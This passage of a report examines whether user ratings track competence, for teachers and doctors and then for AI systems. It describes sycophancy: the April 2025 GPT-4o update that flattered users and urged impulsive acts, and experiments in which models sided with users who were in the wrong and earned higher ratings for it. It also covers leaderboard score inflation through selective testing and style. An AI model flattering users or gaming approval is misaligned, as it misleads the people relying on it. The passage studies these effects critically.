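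Follow-up studies found that the ratings predicted much less outside the original operation. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* also examined sleeve gastrectomy, in which the surgeon removes part of the stomach without rerouting the gut. Surgeons with top, middle and bottom ratings for gastric bypass had sleeve gastrectomy complication rates of 5.7%, 6.4% and 5.5%, which did not differ significantly. One explanation is that skill matters less in a simpler operation.

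*Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* compared peer ratings of videos of the sleeve operation itself with patients' outcomes. The ratings were not significantly related to overall complications, but patients of top-rated surgeons had fewer obstructions, less bleeding and fewer further operations. Serious complications were very rare for all the surgeons, so the study was unlikely to detect a difference in them.

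The ratings also did not predict longer-term outcomes. Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016) followed gastric bypass patients for longer in *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*. Surgeons' rated skill made no difference to the health or weight loss of 3,631 patients after a year, according to The University Record's *Study examines surgical skill and weight loss surgery success*. By then, much depends on what patients eat and how well their clinics support them, which a video of the operation doesn't show. *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter to the journal that published the original study, warned that that study's finding might not hold for other types of surgery, since surgeons perform gastric bypass in a fairly standard way.

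### Actors posing as patients

Researchers can also measure a doctor's care without relying on anyone's overall impression. They train actors, called standardised patients, to present a known illness and send them to clinics as ordinary patients. After each visit, the actor records what the doctor asked, examined and prescribed. The researchers compare this record with a checklist of correct care, which experts agree on before the visits begin.

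When actors pose as patients, every doctor sees the same case, so differences between patients can't distort the comparison. The researchers also know the right diagnosis, which a reviewer reading a real patient's notes may not. And they can vary one thing at a time. In a 2005 trial by Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues, actors made 298 visits to 152 American doctors and varied whether they asked for medicine and how. This separated the effect of the request from the effect of the illness behind it, which most studies of patients' requests can't do. When actors described major depression, doctors prescribed an antidepressant in 31% of visits if the actor asked for nothing, 53% if the actor named a brand and 76% if the actor made a general request for medicine. For a milder condition, where the drugs were less clearly appropriate, the figures were 10%, 55% and 39%, in the same order.

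Standardised patients are expensive, and they suit only some kinds of care. An actor can describe chest pain or low mood, but can't fake a tumour on a scan or undergo an operation. Most studies use single visits, so they provide little evidence about how doctors manage a chronic illness over several years. Doctors may also recognise some of the actors and behave better.

### When does expertise help?

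Experts seem to judge quality best when they see the part of the work that decides the outcome, know what good work looks like, and have learned from how similar work turned out. This is an inference from a few small studies, and none of them varied these conditions separately.

The surgeons who rated gastric bypass probably met all three conditions. They could see the cutting and stitching that can lead to leaks and bleeding, and they had performed the operation themselves and dealt with its complications, often within days. A classroom observer sees the teacher at work but not what pupils will remember at the end of the school year, and may never find out. Principals often do find out, and they were fairly good at identifying the best and worst teachers. With RATE, the feedback was built into the form, because Gargani and Strong chose its questions partly by how well they predicted test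 results. Hill and colleagues' study is harder to explain this way. Its raters had studied high- and low-scoring teachers beforehand and still got half of their predictions wrong. Learning from outcomes may take much more practice than they had.

Part of the contrast between surgery and teaching may come from differences in measurement. The Michigan registry averaged about 500 patients per surgeon, while a primary school teacher may have 25 pupils a year, so complication rates were probably less noisy than value-added scores. At least ten surgeons rated each video, whereas the Measures of Effective Teaching project used about four ratings per teacher. If teaching had been measured as well as surgery, classroom observers might have looked more accurate.

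Nearly all the evidence on expert judges of teaching also comes from school maths. University lecturers who watch a colleague know the subject much better than most classroom observers do, but they usually see one or two lectures and rarely learn how the colleague's students do in later courses. A dean would have little reason to expect such visits to measure learning better than student questionnaires do.

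## Do users' ratings of AI systems track how well the systems serve them?

AI chatbots now do some of the work of teachers and doctors, and their users rate them too. In experiments on tutoring, medical advice, programming and personal advice, users sometimes gave higher ratings to systems that performed better. But they also approved of help that did them little good, or believed it had saved them time when it hadn't. There is much less research on this than on teaching. Most of the experiments compare only two or three versions of a system, so they can't provide an average correlation like those from multisection studies. Many also tested models that companies have since replaced, so they are better evidence of how people rate AI systems than of how well current systems work.

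### Tutoring

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school maths students. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others with GPT Tutor, which gave hints without revealing the answer. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group practised without AI. All the students then took a test on their own.

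KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the GPT Base group did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on the test. The GPT Tutor group did 127% better in practice but only matched them on the test. If students without AI had averaged 30 out of 100 both times, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 on the test, and the GPT Tutor group about 68 and 30.

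A student who rated either chatbot by her practice results would have been pleased with it. She couldn't see how she would have done on the test after practising alone. Bastani and colleagues describe students as using GPT-4 as a "crutch", and the Harvard physics students had similarly felt they learned more when someone else solved the problems. Practice results did rank the two chatbots correctly, since students who used GPT Tutor did better than those who used GPT Base both in practice and on the test. Ratings based on practice could therefore help a school choose between two AI tutors but mislead it about whether either one helps students learn.

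Students' reports of how they study can also miss a large change. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, note that surveys show little effect of AI on students' study habits. They examined ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths platform owned by their employer, McGraw Hill. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems, which a chatbot can easily answer, fell by 26.9% over eleven quarters. It fell by 31.3% in high schools and 9.0% in middle schools, and did not detectably change among ten-year-olds. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto conclude that students also learned less. The surveys may reflect embarrassment as well as poor judgement, since some students may have known they were copying answers and not wanted to admit it.

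In another experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision, with or without off-the-shelf AI. Students with AI enjoyed learning more and scored higher on a test they took without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Average ratings based on enjoyment would therefore have correctly favored AI. But the gains lasted only for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them, a difference that a high average rating would hide.

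Tutoring platforms often have a better measure of learning than students' opinions. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a randomised trial of LearnLM, Google's teaching model, in British classrooms using the maths platform Eedi. Students who had LearnLM's help corrected their misconceptions as well as students taught by human tutors alone. The researchers could measure this from students' work on the platform, without waiting for an exam. They accept that these immediate results are limited evidence of learning over several months. The university studies that followed students into later courses also found the most problems with student ratings over this longer period.

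### Medical advice

Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom can't judge the answer's accuracy. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and generated a second set of answers with OpenAI's GPT-3. Based on four physicians' judgments, the researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. In one experiment, 96 members of the public rated a selection of AI and doctors' answers without knowing who had written them.

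| | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Participants gave slightly higher ratings to the more accurate AI answers. The gap in trust was about a fifth of a standard deviation, or a correlation of roughly 0.1 between an answer's accuracy and one person's rating of it. Patients' ratings of hospitals and general practices are about as weakly related to clinical quality. Averaging many people's ratings of each answer would probably strengthen the relationship, but someone using a chatbot at home has only their own impression. Participants were also nearly as willing to follow low-accuracy advice as high-accuracy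 advice.

It is less clear that people were wrong to prefer the AI answers to the doctors'. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source of each answer, found no significant difference in accuracy. The low-accuracy group also included answers that most of the original physicians had marked "maybe" rather than wrong. Some of the doctors' answers were hurried and full of typing errors. Participants found the AI answers easier to understand, although the two kinds were about equally long.

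Expert raters may have been biased too. Physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower than the doctors' answers for accuracy, strength and completeness. Knowing the source may have caused this, but the blind ratings came from six other physicians, who may have judged differently anyway.

GPT-3 is several generations old, so the experiment is poor evidence about the accuracy of current medical chatbots. Its result about the public may still hold. If newer models make fewer mistakes but write just as clearly, users may find the remaining mistakes no easier to notice.

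*MentalHospital* (2026) found a similar mismatch in psychiatry when it compared 12 language models with 8 human experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated consultations. The experts scored an average of 37 percentage points higher on objective measures of clinical competence than Baichuan-M2, the strongest model built for medicine. But in the subjective assessments, the best models scored 2.16 for expressed empathy and the experts 1.22. The models also scored higher for diagnostic rigour, at 3.14 against 2.54, while the experts did better on professional interviewing. No real patients were involved, so these scores are not user ratings, but they suggest that a system can seem kinder and more rigorous than a clinician while being less competent.

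### Software developers

Programmers should be better judges of AI than pupils or patients, because they can read and run the code it writes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether programmers could tell how much time AI saved them. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each. When it was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

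Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated the reduction at 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of almost 40%.

The developers were competent judges of code. Their projects had high standards, and other programmers usually reviewed their work before it went in. But a developer couldn't observe how long the same task would have taken without AI. The measured times came from the developers' own records of how long they had spent on each task, so their answers to a specific question contradicted their general impression.

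The slowdown probably doesn't apply to newer tools. METR started another experiment in August 2025 with more developers and later models, and published an update in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Among developers from the original study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimated saving was 4%. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who gain the most from AI may be the most likely to refuse, which would make the estimates too low. Refusing to work without AI shows strong approval of it, but also makes it harder to find out whether that approval is justified.

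AI can also be useful in ways other than saving time. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and distinguished how much faster they worked from how much more value they created. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that she would never have made otherwise. She could be right that the AI was valuable even if it saved her no time on work she had already planned.

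An AI system that helps its user may create problems for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. The data are observational, and growing teams or projects might explain part of the increase. But if AI caused it, a satisfied developer's rating would not reflect the extra time colleagues spent reviewing the code.

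### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings affect AI systems more directly than they affect most teachers or doctors, because companies train models on them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the company trains it on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers to many prompts, and a set of reward signals scores them. Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals can reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

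OpenAI also uses ratings to decide whether to release a new version. In an A/B test, it gives the version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use it.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

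The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in its early assessment OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that user feedback had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not report a test that removed only the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from that data.

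Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The other tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, so the company released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

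The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had trained the model. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their feedback produces a more flattering model, which then does well when another group of users rates it. A university would have a similar problem if it coached teachers to raise their student ratings and then used those ratings to check whether their teaching had improved.

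User feedback did help expose the problem, since it was among the things OpenAI monitored over the weekend. Users may have noticed the flattery more the longer they used the model, or OpenAI may simply have heard from more of them. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

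### Do people rate sycophantic answers higher?

The GPT-4o episode doesn't show how sycophancy alone affects ratings, because the update changed several things at once. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments on advice about personal conflicts, and a test of how often 11 models, including GPT-5, sided with users. In 2,000 Reddit posts where other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

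In the first experiment, 804 people each read one of four disputes from Reddit and imagined themselves as the person describing it. Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong. Participants then read a response that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat participants' actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The table shows the difference in average answers between people who got the supportive version and people who got the critical one.

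| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People rated the supportive answers higher and became less willing to do things like apologise. When the conflict was their own, they rated the quality of the supportive answers about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Participants mentioned objectivity or fairness about as often whichever version they got, so many seem to have mistaken the supportive version's agreement for an impartial opinion. Similarly, patients are less satisfied with doctors who refuse their requests.

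The imagined disputes give clearer evidence that sycophancy can earn good ratings for bad advice, provided the Reddit verdicts were right. Nobody judged who was right in participants' own conflicts, so the supportive version may have given some of them correct advice. But the researchers assigned the versions at random, so if participants had rated only whether the advice was correct, the supportive version should have been rated higher only if most participants had been in the right.

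Neither experiment compared flattery with balanced advice. In the second, Cheng and colleagues told the critical model to treat participants' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which a fair adviser would rarely do. Some participants may have disliked its harshness rather than its honesty. A model that tactfully explained both sides might have lost fewer rating points, or none. They also collected ratings immediately after the answers, so they can't tell whether people would still have approved of the advice if the quarrel had later got worse.

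### Votes between two anonymous answers

People also rate AI systems on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or call a tie. Hiding the names prevents a model's reputation from affecting the vote. The site combines the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength π<sub>i</sub> and assumes that

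probability that *i* beats *j* = π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>).

If models A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, A should win 60% of its contests with B and 75% of those with C. The site's software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that voters have never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models link them. It then converts the strengths to a scale like the one used in chess, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

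Chatbot Arena has some advantages over a fixed exam. People ask their own questions, including open-ended ones that a multiple-choice test can't cover, and companies can't memorise all the answers in advance. The questions have also become more demanding, with a growing share about mathematics and coding. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges these points, though it is critical of Chatbot Arena.

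Arena rankings also have a reported correlation of 98.6% with ArenaHard, which uses 500 difficult prompts and an AI judge instead of voters. This is good evidence that the rankings are consistent, but weaker evidence that they are valid, because the prompts came from the Arena and the AI judge's ratings may reflect the same tastes as the voters'.

Surge AI, a company that sells human data labelling, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters often choose an impressive-looking answer over a correct one. In one of its examples, they preferred an answer that invented a fact about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that casual voters are unreliable, and some of the disagreement may reflect its staff's own preferences on questions with no correct answer. But if most of the votes concerned facts, that much disagreement would be alarming.

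A version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that competed on the site in April 2025 illustrates the concern about style. Surge AI reports that when someone asked it the time, it replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question. It reached second place, although people who used the public model didn't find it that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". Users' disappointment may therefore come from the difference between the versions as well as from voters' taste for style.

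### Choosing which scores to publish

Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to the site about how rarely it showed Cohere's model to voters.

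Singh and colleagues measured how much a company could gain by testing several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best score. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. The gap was noise, but a company that could hide the lower score would benefit from it. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Unpublished results could inflate the early correlations for student ratings in the same way.

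The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are less convincing. In one passage, testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, while in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the plotted numbers had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena.

The operators also disputed the claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, saying the true figure was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about how to define "open". Singh and colleagues counted 8.9% of the Arena's data as going to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Together these make 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

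LMArena's operators defended private testing itself, saying it is good if testing helps companies match the preferences of millions of people, The Decoder reports. They also pointed out that they publish a score only for the version a company releases. Willison, who writes a blog about AI, replied that companies could still choose the version with the highest score and leave the others unpublished. If the released version keeps collecting votes, luck should affect its score less over time. But the company will still have chosen the version that voters liked most, which is a problem only if readers take the score as a measure of competence.

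Training on Arena data can raise a model's apparent ranking without making it more knowledgeable. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of data from the site. Without any Arena data, the model won 23.5% of its ArenaHard comparisons with a Meta model. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. The Arena data may still have made the model more helpful in conversation, which MMLU doesn't measure.

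*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) draws on Singh and colleagues to argue that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than how well a model performs in long and consequential tasks. Singh and colleagues did not test persuasiveness, so their results don't establish that leaderboards measure it. But an Arena vote usually follows a short exchange, from which a voter can't judge whether a model would finish a week-long project or give good advice over several months.

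### When can users check the answer?

Ratings are probably most informative when a failure is obvious. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. This is plausible, since users can tell when a chatbot ignores their question or writes code that won't run. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because a clear, polite answer can still be wrong. Arena voters may be able to run code or check a sum before they vote, but they have to look up unfamiliar facts, and they can vote without doing any of this.

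Checking an answer also isn't always enough to tell users how well a system serves them. The maths students could see that their practice answers were right, and the developers could test their code, but neither group could see how they would have done without AI. None of these experiments varied whether users could check the result, so the importance of checking remains an inference. Researchers could test it by giving some voters an answer key or time to run the code, and seeing whether their votes agreed more closely with independent measures of performance.

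## How much weight can user ratings carry as evidence that an AI system is competent?

How much weight user ratings deserve depends on how closely they correlate with competence at the task in question. No published study appears to have measured this across many AI systems, so the correlations found in teaching and medicine are the nearest guide. At those correlations, the higher-rated of two professionals is the more competent one only somewhat more often than a coin toss would predict.

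### From a correlation to a decision

Suppose a dean has to choose between two teachers drawn at random, and that ratings and quality are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and a straight line describes the trend between them. If their correlation is r, the chance that the higher-rated teacher is really the better one is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from looking at differences. The gap between the two teachers' ratings and the gap between their quality also have a correlation of r. With both gaps on a scale where the standard deviation is 1, the gap in quality equals r times the gap in ratings, plus √(1 − r²) times a random amount unrelated to the ratings.

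If we plot the gap in ratings on the horizontal axis and the random amount on the vertical axis, the points form a round cloud, so the chance of landing in any wedge from the center depends only on the wedge's angle. Cases where the first teacher has the higher rating fill the right half of the cloud, an angle of π. Within that half, the cases where she is also the better teacher fill an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing the second angle by the first gives the formula.

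| Correlation | Where it comes from | Chance that the higher-rated one is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Teaching, Uttl and colleagues' corrected average | 54% |
| 0.18 | English general practices, the highest in the national study | 56% |
| 0.30 | Teaching, the 2026 meta-analysis | 60% |
| 0.43 | Teaching, Cohen's average from 1981 | 64% |

The dean would need a correlation of 0.71 to be right three times out of four, and 0.95 to be right nine times out of ten.

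*Unbiased, reliable, and valid student evaluations can still be unfair* (Esarey and Valdes, 2020) simulates a million teachers to see how often a university would go wrong even with sensible rules that ignore small gaps in ratings. Its assumptions favour the ratings. They have a correlation of 0.4 with teaching quality, about the highest that the research supports, and no bias against any group, and a teacher's average never varies by chance. The simulation uses percentile ranks, so its results don't depend on the scale of any particular form.

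When Esarey and Valdes compared pairs of teachers, the worse teacher had the higher rating almost 37% of the time, as the formula predicts. Ignoring pairs with similar ratings reduced the error rate, but it fell to 10% only when the two ratings were about 39 percentile points apart, and to 5% at about 54 points. Only 21% of pairs were at least 54 points apart, so a dean who required that gap could not have used the ratings to decide between the teachers in the other 79%.

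They also tested a rule that flags the lowest-rated fifth of teachers. More than 27% of the flagged teachers were better than the median teacher. More than 18% of the teachers in the top 5% for ratings were no better than the median, which is a concern for any university that bases teaching prizes on ratings. With a correlation of 0.12 instead of 0.4, the same model implies that about 43% of the lowest-rated fifth would be better than the median.

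These error rates depend on the shape of the relationship as well as its strength. In another example, Esarey and Valdes kept the correlation at about 0.4 but assumed that most teachers were adequate and a small group were reliably bad and poorly rated. Fewer than 1% of the teachers in the lowest-rated tenth were then better than the median, compared with more than 21% when ratings and quality followed ordinary bell curves. Low ratings can therefore be useful for identifying a few very bad performers, even if ratings are poor for ranking everyone else. A university rarely knows which situation it is in, because it can't observe quality directly.

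### Why more raters don't solve the problem

A popular chatbot can collect millions of ratings, while a teacher may get 15. The extra ratings reduce random error in the average, but they don't change what the average measures.

Even if researchers measure quality perfectly, noise in the ratings lowers their correlation with quality, multiplying it by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the average over an unlimited number of raters has a correlation of 0.30 with quality, and the actual ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.30 × √0.5, or about 0.21. Collecting k times as many ratings raises their reliability from R to kR / (1 + (k − 1)R) if the errors in the ratings are independent.

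| Number of ratings | Reliability | Correlation with quality | Chance that the higher-rated one is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 0.50 | 0.21 | 57% |
| 4 times as many | 0.80 | 0.27 | 59% |
| 10 times as many | 0.91 | 0.29 | 59% |
| 100 times as many | 0.99 | 0.30 | 60% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.30 | 60% |

Collecting more ratings helps a little at first and then hardly at all, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ from one rater to the next. If most users prefer confident answers to hesitant ones, the average of a million ratings will still reflect that preference, even though its margin of error will be tiny.

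A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for teaching. In *The reliability of student evaluations of teaching*, Buchanan, Miranda and Stephens (2025) analysed more than 30 years of ratings from a large public university in the United States. Reliability was highest, at about 0.50, when the same instructor taught the same course more than once in a semester, according to *When are student evaluations of teaching actually reliable?*, a summary by Student Voice AI, a company that sells analysis of student feedback. The summary also reports that reliability declined slightly over the 30 years and that instructors whom students considered fair did not get more consistent ratings.

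This finding is less encouraging than the older view in *Students' Evaluations of University Teaching* (Marsh, 1984), which described class-average ratings as reliable and stable. The two findings may differ partly because researchers use "reliable" for different comparisons. Students in one class may largely agree with each other, while the next class disagrees with them. A dean who wants to predict how someone will teach next year needs agreement between classes.

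Raters disagree partly because the same teacher suits some students better than others. *How reliable are students' evaluations of teaching quality?* divided the variation in 4,224 evaluations by 480 students into parts due to the course, the teacher, the student, and the particular combination of student and teacher. The combination accounted for the most variation, which means that students differed in which teachers they preferred, apart from how good the teachers were overall or how generously each student rated. If AI users vary in the same way, a system's average rating could be precise and still be a poor guide to how well the system will suit a particular user.

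Defenders of ratings can also use low reliability as an argument. Multisection studies correlate the ratings of single sections with exam results, so the noise in those ratings already lowers their estimates. If the reliability was 0.5, averaging each teacher's ratings over many sections would raise Cohen's correlation substantially, from 0.43 to about 0.61, but Uttl and colleagues' only from 0.12 to about 0.17. Esarey and Valdes therefore made generous assumptions, but not quite the most generous possible.

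### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers use safety cases to decide whether evidence is good enough to rely on. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and they have since spread to industries such as car-making and healthcare. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks for AI.

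A safety case consists of a claim the developer wants others to believe, evidence the developer has observed, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim that releasing a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support it: that the system would give attackers no real help with conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Each needs its own argument and evidence.

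User feedback can serve as evidence in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists user studies as one form of empirical evidence, alongside testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). It treats logs and monitoring from real use as another kind of evidence. But including ratings in a safety case doesn't establish how strongly they support its claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two.

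Feakins and colleagues also object that developers mostly write safety cases after building a system, to justify releasing it. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not simply because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. A good score from users just before release is limited evidence in the same way that a test flight without a crash is.

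Competence and safety are different claims, although safety often depends on competence. A medical chatbot is safe for patients only if its advice is accurate enough. But in the cyber example, the developer argues that the system is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, so greater competence would weaken that argument.

### From "users rate it highly" to "it is competent"

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot gives competent advice about common illnesses, and its evidence is that 93% of ratings are positive. To connect the two, it would have to argue that:

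- the people who left ratings resemble those who will rely on the advice, including those who gave up on the chatbot;
- users can tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice;
- mistakes become apparent before users rate;
- the company has not raised the ratings by making the answers more pleasing without making them more accurate;
- 93% approval corresponds to an acceptable rate of mistakes.

Even if user ratings ranked AI systems perfectly by accuracy, they would not show whether any system was accurate enough to use. A correlation between ratings and accuracy describes only order and relative distance, so the best-liked of ten medical chatbots could be the most accurate of the ten and still be too inaccurate to use.

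User ratings can be only weakly related to accuracy. In the experiment on medical answers by Shekar and colleagues, members of the public judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. At these rates, if 80% of a chatbot's answers are accurate, one person judging an answer valid raises the chance that it is accurate to only 81%. A judgment that an answer is invalid is rarer but much more informative, lowering the chance to 61%.

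By the same figures, a chatbot that answered accurately 80% of the time would get 93.4% approval, and one that answered accurately 90% of the time would get 94.2%. Halving the number of inaccurate answers would therefore raise approval by less than one percentage point. A company with enough users could measure that difference precisely, but a small change in tone could easily produce a larger one. These estimates rest on one small experiment with an old model, and blatantly wrong answers might have lowered approval more.

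An argument with several steps is also weaker than any one of its steps. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of the cyber case and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). If the five assumptions about the medical chatbot were independent and the company were 90% sure of each, it could be only 59% sure of all five. Barrett and colleagues note that confidence can be higher when several different lines of argument support the same claim. This is a reason to combine ratings with other evidence. They also recommend that people outside the company look for flaws, since developers tend to have blind spots about their own systems.

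Esarey and Valdes show how much combining different kinds of evidence can help. If four measures of teaching each correlate at 0.4 with quality, and their errors are unrelated, their average correlates at about 0.66. The higher-scoring of two teachers would then be the better one 73% of the time, compared with 63% for a single measure. If the measures share most of their errors and correlate at 0.9 with each other, their average correlates with quality at only about 0.42. Thumbs, star scores and votes between answers may all reward the same pleasant style, so an AI company that combined all three might gain little. An audit by experts or a test of what users learned would probably add more.

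### Where AI systems are easier to judge than teachers

Ratings might track competence better for AI systems than for teachers, because AI systems may differ more in competence. At the Air Force Academy, differences between calculus professors affected marks so little that students would have needed sharp judgement to notice the effect. An old, small AI model can solve far fewer problems than a leading current one.

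More variation in quality raises the correlation between ratings and quality if nothing else about the ratings changes. If AI systems differed three times as much as teachers do, a correlation of 0.12 would become 0.34, and one of 0.30 would become 0.69. However, AI systems may also differ more in style, which would lower the correlation. People also usually need ratings to compare a few close competitors, or a new version with the previous one, rather than an obsolete model with a leading one. Differences in competence may then be as small as those between professors in the same department.

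Users can also check some outputs. A programmer can run the code, and a student can substitute an answer back into an equation. Students have no similar way to check, when a lecture ends, whether it has worked.

Random assignment is rare in research on teaching and hospitals, but it is easier with AI systems because an online service can do it with a few lines of code. The service can also give the same question to several systems, whereas two teachers can't both teach a student the same lesson for the first time. Randomisation prevents a system from earning better ratings by attracting abler or more generous users, but it doesn't make users better at judging competence.

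### Where AI systems are harder to judge

The most serious difference that weakens user ratings as evidence is that companies can train an AI system on user approval. A teacher who wants better ratings can become more lenient or entertaining, but only within the limits of her personality and working week. Training can adjust every answer a system gives, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggested.

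Choosing between finished versions of a model by their ratings is enough to weaken those ratings as evidence of competence. Suppose a company makes 27 versions and releases the one with the highest rating. On average, that version's rating will be about 2 standard deviations above the mean of the 27. Its competence will be only about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean if the correlation between ratings and competence is 0.30, and about 0.24 if the correlation is 0.12. The company still gets a better model than it would by choosing at random, but much of the lead in ratings comes from things other than competence.

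Training an AI system on user ratings can do more damage than using ratings to choose between versions, because training can create behaviour that none of the original versions had. If flattery raises ratings more easily than accuracy does, ratings may rise while competence stays the same or falls. A correlation between ratings and competence that researchers measured before the training would then no longer apply. People who rely on ratings would need to know whether the company had trained the system on ratings, and which ones it had used.

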